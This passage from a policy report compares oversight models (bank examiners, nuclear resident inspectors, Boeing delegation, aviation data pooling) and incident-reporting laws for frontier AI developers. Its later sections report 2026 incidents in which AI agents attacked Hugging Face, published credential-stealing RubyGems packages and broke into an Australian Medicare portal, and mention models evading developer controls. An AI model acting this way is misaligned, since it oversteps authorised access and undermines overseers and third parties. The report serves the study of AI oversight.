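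All three economists worked for the New York Fed, which has an interest in finding that supervision works. They acknowledge that differences they could not measure, such as local competition, might explain part of the result. The method also leaves out the largest banks, which most resemble the leading AI companies, because no lower-ranked bank elsewhere is big enough to compare with them.

### Federal and state examiners

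The nearby supervisors in these studies all worked for national bodies. State examiners are local in another sense, since they answer to a state government that also cares about local jobs. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state examiners by using a rule that has them take turns examining the same state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, neither group should systematically examine banks in worse condition.

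Each examination ends with a rating from 1, the best, to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners issued 62 percent of the downgrades, and 69 percent of those to 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often, so ratings tended to worsen in federal examinations and improve in state ones. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital after a federal examination.

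Later bank outcomes are evidence against the idea that state examiners were more lenient because they knew the banks better and rightly saw less danger. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe trouble at that bank. A weak local economy could cause both leniency and failures, so these correlations are less convincing than the comparison of ratings. Still, if lenient examiners had better information, they should not have been wrong so often.

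Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment was the strongest explanation for the leniency. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners were corrupt or hoped for jobs at the banks. State examiners seem to have gone easy on banks because strictness might have hurt local borrowers when unemployment was high. A state government that relies on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue could come under similar pressure, even if all its inspectors are honest.

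The bank studies together suggest that it is better to have supervisors near a company, as long as their employer does not depend on the company or its neighbours. The METR evaluators at Anthropic meet this condition only in part. Anthropic does not employ them, but they need its consent to stay.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day.

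Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify.

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had criticised its plans for a shortage of cash in late 2021 and marked down its governance in the summer of 2022. They then began preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing these faults, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed more than six months later. They were slower still to notice the danger from interest rates, and issued no formal finding on it until November 2022.

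According to KQED, the review partly blamed changes in 2019 that exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a shift towards less assertive supervision. Some staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting. Such pressure most limits the use of soft information, because a supervisor who suspects that managers do not understand their own bank may be unable to prove it until the bank is in trouble. Barr had reason to stress this explanation, because his predecessor made the changes, but the explanation fits the long delay over the agreement.

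More examiners would not have helped much with the problems already on the list. A deadline might have helped, if missing it had automatically sent the matter to someone who could restrict the bank's growth. Such deadlines matter even more for AI companies, because a company may replace its best model within six months.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A plant typically has two inspectors, who have an office on site and may go almost anywhere without an escort. The plant's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors visit the control room, read the logs, watch repairs and tests, and follow up on selected faults from the plant's own list. They report to a regional office, which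 also sends specialists for particular inspections. More senior officials make major decisions, such as whether to order a reactor to shut down.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a hole the size of an American football. The lid was about 17 centimetres of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Control rods entered through nozzles in the lid, and one nozzle had cracked. The reactor's cooling water, which contained boric acid, had leaked through the crack for years, and the acid had eaten through the carbon steel. Only the lining, less than a centimetre thick, still held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and it was not designed to do so. If it had burst, the reactor would have depended on its emergency cooling systems.

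Several groups had part of the evidence well before the discovery.

| Who | What they had | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Plant staff | Photographs from April 2000 of rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid | The company gave the NRC a misleading account of how well it had cleaned and inspected the lid |
| Resident inspectors | A report of the deposits, and signs that acid was clogging the filters of air monitors | They did not recognise the danger, and did not fully inform colleagues |
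| NRC specialists | Knowledge of cracked nozzles at similar reactors, and of what boric acid does to steel | They did not have the full local picture |
| Senior NRC officials | A draft order that would have shut the reactor by the end of 2001 | They let the plant run until February 2002 after the company objected |

The filters were perhaps the best clue. They had once needed changing about every month, but by late 2001 they needed it about every other day. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the residents had not known that such signs could mean serious trouble. Some of their colleagues might have known this if they had heard about the signs.

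An inspector could have reported the state of the filters in one sentence. But the residents didn't have the general knowledge to see that it was worth reporting, and the specialists who had that knowledge didn't know the local facts that would have made it urgent. A short notice telling every resident what a leaking nozzle might look like from inside the plant could have connected the specialists' knowledge with those facts. AI evaluators will need the same kind of help, because a strange entry in a company's log may mean little to someone who hasn't heard about a similar incident elsewhere.

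The NRC let the plant keep running for a different reason. Its inspector general found in December 2002 that officials had made the decision largely to limit the cost to the company. These officials worked far from the plant, so distance had not kept them from being lenient. The company also made their task harder by deceiving them. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million in a deal to avoid prosecution.

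The Davis-Besse case shows that unlimited access to a site is of little use to inspectors who do not know what to look for. It does not show how often resident inspectors fail, because investigators studied it only after it came close to disaster. Nobody writes a long report about a leak that an inspector notices and the plant promptly repairs.

### Boeing's certification staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades relied on manufacturers' employees to help check new airliners, because it has too few engineers to check every part. The FAA once appointed these employees, and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed its own, while the FAA supervised the arrangement as a whole. During the certification of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of these Boeing employees. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's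 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation.

These engineers were as close to the design as any observer could be, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion while they judged its aircraft for the government. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, they had excellent information and possibly a large *b*.

The danger was in software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that several employees with delegated authority had known about this test, but none had told the FAA.

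In 2016 Boeing gave its MCAS software much more power over the aircraft and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA officials who set the requirements for pilot training did not know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

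A slow reaction in a simulator is hard information, which anyone at the FAA could have understood from one telephone call. Pressure and fear of the consequences of reporting it may explain why nobody called. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the responding employees with delegated authority perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported that pressure. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people whom companies choose for this role and to give them FAA advisers they can speak to directly.

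Delegated certification had worked well enough before the crashes. American airlines had a very good safety record in the preceding decade, and the FAA could not have certified their aircraft without manufacturers' engineers. It failed on a new and poorly understood system, in an aircraft that Boeing was hurrying to market against a competitor. Most frontier AI models are similarly new, poorly understood and hurried to market, which is a reason to be careful about relying on risk reports by a developer's own safety staff. Those staff would at least need a protected way to contact somebody outside the company.

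### Capture and its remedies

*Material capture* occurs when overseers stand to gain from leniency, for instance through fees, a renewed contract or a future job. The Gujarat auditors are a clear case, and the pressure on Boeing's engineers was similar. *Cultural capture* occurs when overseers come to see issues the way the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak, who developed this idea after the 2008 financial crisis, argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they admire, know personally or consider part of their own group. Regulators influenced in this way may sincerely believe they are following the evidence.

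Either kind is most harmful where officials have a lot of discretion. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that supervisors sometimes have real power with little accountability, and would use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work. Wills thinks frontier AI is such a case.

Central payment remedies material capture, but it may do little about cultural capture. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suspected that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, better incentives were enough to make the same auditors much more honest. But those auditors made only brief visits, so the result is weak evidence about an evaluator who works alongside a company's staff for a year.

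**Rotation** means moving overseers to another company after a set time. The Federal Reserve limits team members to five years at one bank, and the heads of the New York teams have stayed about 2.3 years on average. The Comptroller's office warned in 2013, as Lim and colleagues note, that examiners who stay at one bank for many years may "get stale". Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found support for this concern in nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers to global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Rotation alone is not enough, however. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports, since each plant could choose another obliging auditor.

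When supervisors rotate, some knowledge of people and habits is lost. A supervisor who leaves after two years may only just have learned which managers give straight answers. The loss could be smaller than it seems, because Gopalan and colleagues found that banks with longer relationships with a closed office reacted less to its closure. Those banks should have reacted more if long acquaintance had been the main benefit of a local office. At an AI company, knowledge of the models goes out of date quickly, but knowing which engineer reads the alerts properly stays useful. A new evaluator could learn much of this by working alongside the old one for a month.

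**Cooling-off periods** make officials wait before joining companies they have overseen. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they were responsible for. The evidence that officials need such a rule is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for a job. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. There is little direct evidence that a waiting period makes supervision stricter.

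A one-year ban on working for AI companies after leaving government would make recruitment harder. People who understand frontier models can earn far more at AI companies than in government, and a year away from the field would make much of their knowledge obsolete, so some would refuse a government post. A ban that covers only the company they oversaw would deter fewer people. The government could also pay them during the wait, which would be a small expense compared with the loss of their expertise.

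**Outside review** has the best evidence of the three. The back-checks in Gujarat were part of the package of reforms that made auditors honest. American banking provides a second case. Many state-chartered banks used to have both federal and state oversight in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the agencies began to alternate in the 1990s, supervision became more lenient than it had been with the tougher federal examiners always present. State examiners could undo the federal examiners' work when their turn came.

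More reviewers can also mean more delay. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation attributed much of the failure to delayed action by two federal agencies that oversaw the bank inconsistently.

Outside review loses soft information if the reviewers only read files, because observers then concentrate on what they can document, as Stein's loan officers do. Gujarat's back-checkers avoided this by visiting the plants and taking their own measurements. A reviewer of an AI evaluation could likewise spend a few days at the company, repeat some of the tests and talk to the same engineers without the resident evaluator present.

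## Sector regulators, state offices and incident reports

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors each oversee one industry they know well. But a frontier AI company may sell the same model to hospitals, banks and airlines, so the officials who understand how people use the model rarely deal with its developer. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have tried to address this by requiring developers to report serious incidents. However, most of the best-known incidents of 2026 were either not covered by these requirements or were borderline cases.

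### What a sector regulator can and cannot see

A medical regulator can find out which patients a model affects, what happens to them, and how doctors worked before they had it, none of which can be learned from the model alone. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an evaluation of a widely used American program that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared its alerts with the records of more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program had missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts in 18 percent of all stays. It was far simpler than a frontier model, and the fault was found by researchers rather than a regulator. But they needed patients' records, which a health regulator can often demand and an AI office usually cannot.

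Sector regulators also know what normal practice looks like. A bank supervisor has a rough idea of how often loan officers overrule a computer's recommendation. If that rate drops to almost zero after a bank adopts a new model, the supervisor can ask whether the model is very good or staff have stopped checking its recommendations. An aviation inspector might notice the same change in a maintenance crew. An AI office that tests only the model can measure its error rate, but can't tell whether staff still catch the errors.

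A sector regulator usually sees only the company that uses the model. Suppose an update makes a model misread decimal commas, so that a hospital in Lyon gives a patient the wrong dose and a bank in Milan sends a payment a thousand times too large. The medical regulator questions the hospital, and the hospital questions its software supplier, which may not know that the developer changed anything. The banking regulator works through a similar chain. Each regulator would probably blame a bug in one supplier's product. They can't inspect the model or its training, and they have no reason to call each other.

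Some uses also fall between legal categories. In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot that a doctor consults about a difficult case may therefore fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's authority, even though the patient faces the same danger as with a regulated device.

### The British approach

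Britain built its policy on sector regulators. In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government decided against creating an AI regulator. Existing regulators would use the powers they already had to apply five principles in their own fields. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. The government expected gaps and inconsistencies, so it also planned central functions to monitor how the system worked, assess risks that crossed sectors and watch for new ones.

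The regulators' weak point was AI skills. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute interviewed regulators for the government in 2022, found that their readiness for AI varied widely, and recommended a shared pool of expertise. In February 2024 the government gave regulators £10 million to build up their capabilities, enough to employ about 100 specialists across all of them for one year at £100,000 each. A House of Commons committee called the sum clearly insufficient that May. The government had already given £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Britain has a central body that knows a lot about models and many regulators that know a lot about how models are used, but it spent far more on the central body.

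The law also left gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned in 2023 that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator with a full view of how employers used AI. Finance has one of the stronger regimes. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate outside suppliers as critical to the financial system, giving financial regulators direct powers over them. But Parliament's Treasury Committee found in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, and criticised the authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI.

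The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. As of December 2026, the AI Security Institute still tests models by agreement with their developers. The British approach is sensible for overseeing AI in a hospital or a bank, where the regulator has both knowledge and power, but it gives no regulator much control over the developer.

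### How an incident becomes a report

Incident-reporting laws put the duty on the developer instead. A report has to pass through several steps, which the three main laws handle differently.

| Step | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the duty apply? | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who must report? | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
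| What counts? | Mostly incidents that have already killed or injured people, or caused $1 billion in damage | Much the same | "Serious incidents", a disputed term |
| How fast? | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who receives the report? | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office |

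The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU law sets firmer deadlines, from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to property.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only four things in each incident report: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved the company's own use of the model. A company that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can report incidents through the same office.

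Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This may be the most useful part of the law, because it covers models the public has never seen. But the duty applies only to assessments the company has carried out. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* and its accompanying recommendations for California that a developer can limit what the office learns by assessing its internal use less thoroughly.

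The definition of a reportable incident causes more trouble than the deadlines. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, the company would often have no duty to report it. One category, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, requires no physical harm. But it applies only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a company can seldom judge with confidence.

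The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53, California's first AI safety law. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but that August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

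California also has difficulty passing reports on. The Office of Emergency Services may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It has no authority to warn other developers whose systems have the same weakness, and LawAI considers its authority to tell other states only arguable. The public gets an anonymised summary once a year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York also exempts its reports from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

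Ziosi and colleagues, in their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, see SB 53 chiefly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They conclude that California still has to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. They also count triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Their report is more a guide to carrying out the law than a measurement of its results, and the state has yet to publish a count of incidents. If the first summary lists few or none, the law's definition of an incident will be at least as good an explanation as good safety.

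In September, Governor Gavin Newsom used *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) to ask for advice on extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents. The recommendations came out in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, state safety standards, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. LawAI wants a duty to report observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also wants developers to report near misses and the state to have power to investigate. Observable events are the right basis for reporting because a company can tell whether its agent broke into a server much more easily than whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased.

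All this needs legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). An amendment passed in 2027 would ordinarily apply from 2028, unless a two-thirds vote allowed it to take effect sooner.

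### What the EU means by a serious incident

The European definition has a different flaw. The AI Act's drafters wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack on Hugging Face, but LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

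The European Commission reads the term more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. It adds that the reporting duty is meant to alert regulators to dangers they would otherwise miss, and that a narrow reading would defeat this purpose. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, though the Commission is the only enforcer.

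LawAI's reading fits the law's purpose better, but a company could fairly object that developers should be able to tell from the text what they have to report, since breaking the duty can lead to a very large fine. The Commission could answer much of this objection by stating plainly in its guidelines that attacks by models count.

Internal models raise a second problem because the Act applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Another model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a useful report would then have to cover the internal model too. An attack by internal models alone might go unreported.

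OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but did not report one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions as aviation regulators do. Companies might then report more borderline cases, but the protection would need an exception for recklessness.

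### The Medicare portal

A third incident shows how the time is spent. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal version of an OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed.

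| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team finds and documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The company found the breach while reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Its records mention the breach by 12 August, but the company may have found it somewhat earlier.

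OpenAI then emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff did not notice the message for almost 36 hours, until a daily check on a Friday afternoon. They began validating it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. Checking first is reasonable when a stranger sends a tip, but less so when a developer is admitting what its own model has done. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

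Discovery took the most time, but the clearest failure was that OpenAI documented the breach and then waited four weeks to report it. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised, so the company may have wanted to finish its review first. But a short warning in August would have let Services Australia repair the portal while OpenAI continued its review.

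Better reporting rules would have removed only part of the delay. If there had been a central register with a 72-hour deadline, a definition that covered the breach, and staff who knew whom to call in Canberra and did so within a day, the government would have learned of the breach after about 58 days instead of 92. The first 54 days would remain because the deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident. A company that checks for incidents less often can therefore take longer to report them, which is why LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

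No existing register would have guaranteed even that saving. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so SB 53 would not have required a report, and New York's similar law was not yet in force. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU AI Office. If California had received a report, it could have told the US federal government but had no express authority to tell the Australian government.

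A local observer at OpenAI might have shortened the first stage without reading billions of runs, by asking in the spring whether anything was checking internal agents for attacks on outside systems. The answer would have exposed the gap. During the second stage, an evaluator who knew of the breach and had the right to contact a government could have saved nearly all of the 29 days. But the escalation rules that Charnock and colleagues recommend would have sent the concern first to a senior employee and then to the board. Services Australia was also a local observer, with direct access to its own server, but it apparently noticed nothing until the email arrived.

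### State experiments and scarce experts

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single American state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Supporters of state AI laws make much the same argument. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the state the test bed for governing frontier models in the absence of federal action, and Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will inform federal policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

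As experiments, though, the state laws are badly designed. California and New York set different deadlines but define incidents in nearly the same way, so neither law would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. They also regulate the same few companies. A developer that must report to New York within 72 hours will probably have the report ready for California at the same time, so nobody will be able to tell what effect California's longer deadline would have had. Each state may get only a handful of reports a year, and keeps them confidential. Illinois has at least tried something different by requiring annual audits.

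Each state needs its own specialists. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general then set up a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). People who can judge an incident report are hard to find and retain. Since finishing their work on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI.

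California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so the state seems to accept the case against scattered rules within its own borders. Anyone who thinks that clause is wise has some reason to want a single federal rule, provided that the rule exists and somebody enforces it.

The federal government has so far offered little to replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Justice Department has since set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses notes that California's are among its targets. If the task force succeeded before Congress passed a law, developers would have fewer reporting duties, and the federal government, which still tests models only with developers' consent, would know no more than before. For now, this potential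 loss of reporting is a better argument for the state laws than their value as experiments.

The states can reduce the duplication without waiting for Congress. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that they exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. California would probably need clearer authority to take part. SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's rule, if the federal rule is at least as strict. But the federal rule need not require that California receive any reports, so the state could have less paperwork but no reports on the companies in its own territory.

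## What a centre adds by combining reports

Sharing reports between offices is worthwhile only if someone can learn more from several of them together than from any single report. *Fusion* means combining partial reports to reach a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Simple arithmetic shows that fusion can add a great deal or nothing.

### The arithmetic of fusion

Suppose several AI companies use the same tool to monitor their AI agents, and there is a 1 percent chance that the tool has a hidden fault. Evaluators at three of the companies each find an unexplained gap in the logs. Such a gap is four times as likely with a faulty tool as with a sound one.

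The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99. An evaluator who finds one gap should multiply them by 4, which gives 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4 percent. Few people would raise an alarm over that. A central office with all three reports can multiply by 4 three times, which gives 64 to 99, or about 39 percent. That is enough to justify taking the tool apart, and a fourth report would raise the chance to 72 percent.

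The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether the tool is faulty, a gap at one company doesn't change the chance of a gap at another. Suppose instead that none of the evaluators had looked at the logs, and all three had heard about a gap from the same engineer at the tool's supplier. The office would then have three reports but only one sign, and the chance of a fault would still be about 4 percent. An office that did not know about the engineer would overestimate that chance tenfold. Evaluators therefore need to state in their reports how they got their information.

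Reports of no gap are also evidence. Suppose a gap appears at 40 percent of companies if the tool is faulty and at 10 percent if it is sound. Each company with no gap then multiplies the odds of a fault by 60/90, or two thirds. If ten evaluators checked and only three found a gap, the other seven results bring the chance of a fault back down to just under 4 percent. An office that receives only the three reports of gaps cannot tell whether three evaluators checked or ten.

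### When to require agreement

Combining reports into a probability still leaves open who should be able to trigger action. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of members who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. Any one member can approve a project in what they called a *polyarchy*, while a *hierarchy* requires approval at every level. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

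The same reasoning applies to safety alarms. Suppose three observers examine the same model. Each detects a real fault 60 percent of the time and raises a false alarm over a sound model 5 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The last two columns of the table show the expected results for 1,000 models, of which 10 are faulty.

| Who can trigger action | Faults detected | False alarm rate | Faulty models caught | Sound models stopped |
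|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single observer, working alone | 60% | 5% | 6 | about 50 |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% | 9 | 141 |
| Any two of three | 65% | 0.7% | 6 or 7 | 7 |
| All three together | 22% | 0.01% | 2 | fewer than 1 |

Requiring two of the three observers to agree catches more faulty models than relying on a single observer and cuts false alarms to about a seventh. Acting on a report from any one of the three catches about 3 more faulty models than requiring two, but stops 134 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a faulty model does more than about 47 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one model in ten were faulty, instead of one in a hundred, the figure would be about 4.

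A central office should therefore take simple steps, such as making a phone call or repeating the test, after a single alarm, but usually wait for agreement before taking disruptive ones, such as halting a release. If the fault could cause a catastrophe, one alarm may justify even a disruptive step. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how much agreement a committee should require, and included the cost of having more people evaluate each project.

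A rule that requires agreement can fail badly if the observers are looking at different things. An evaluator at one AI company may be the only outsider who could see a fault there, so the office would get a second alarm only if it sent someone else to look. The rule also does little if the observers share a source, because agreement between two out of three then gives the office no independent confirmation.

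### Pooled reports in aviation

Aviation has pooled safety reports for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

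The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send them to NASA, which cannot fine anyone or suspend a licence. NASA removes the names and puts reports in a public database. It also alerts the authorities to hazards and publishes newsletters that airlines use in training. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

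A central database helps only if someone searches it for the right thing. In August 2006 an airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The FAA then searched millions of old records and found 116 earlier events of the same kind. Jay Pardee, who ran the FAA's safety analysis, told Rosenkrans (2008), in *Preventive Fusion*, that a single airline's records would probably have contained at most one such event. This is strong evidence for pooling reports, but many of these records were already in national databases before the crash.

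In 2007 the FAA and the airlines started Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines pilots' reports with data from flight recorders, radar, weather records and maps. Airlines did not want to hand such sensitive data to their regulator, so they deal with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research centre for the FAA. At first the airlines kept the original data on their own computers and let MITRE query it. A board of FAA and industry representatives decides what to study. By 2020 ASIAS had 45 airlines, more than 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports, according to the FAA (2020).

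Its first study concerned cockpit alarms that warn of high ground ahead. Pilots were getting many of them near mountain airports, and each airline could see where its own aircraft had received them. ASIAS analysts compared the alarm locations with terrain maps, radar tracks and the *minimum vectoring altitudes*, the lowest heights to which controllers may direct aircraft in each area. Near Oakland, California, the alarms clustered where aircraft were following controllers' instructions over high ground. The FAA had set several of the minimum altitudes badly, and only it could correct them. In *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009), Don Gunther, an airline safety executive who co-chaired the ASIAS board, said that airlines studying their own alarms would not have found this. The FAA then searched for the same pattern at other airports and found more cases.

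Gunther and Pardee had an interest in promoting the programme. But the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit critical of ASIAS in other respects, confirmed that the Californian study led to the discovery of other places with frequent alarms. It is less clear how much danger the study removed. Many of the alarms were false or overcautious, and the main risk was that crews would learn to ignore them. A safety manager at Southwest Airlines said some crews were already ignoring them.

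### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River, and the route passed under the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach.

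The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found ample evidence of the danger in existing records. Its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives figures for encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport, and for automated alerts, which also covered other aircraft.

| Record | What it contained | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
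| Radar data, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, including 85 within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | FAA, ASIAS |
| Automated risk alerts, June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 alerts | FAA, ASIAS |
| Pilots' reports to airlines, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls | FAA, ASIAS |
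| NASA's confidential reports, 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports, October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | Army |

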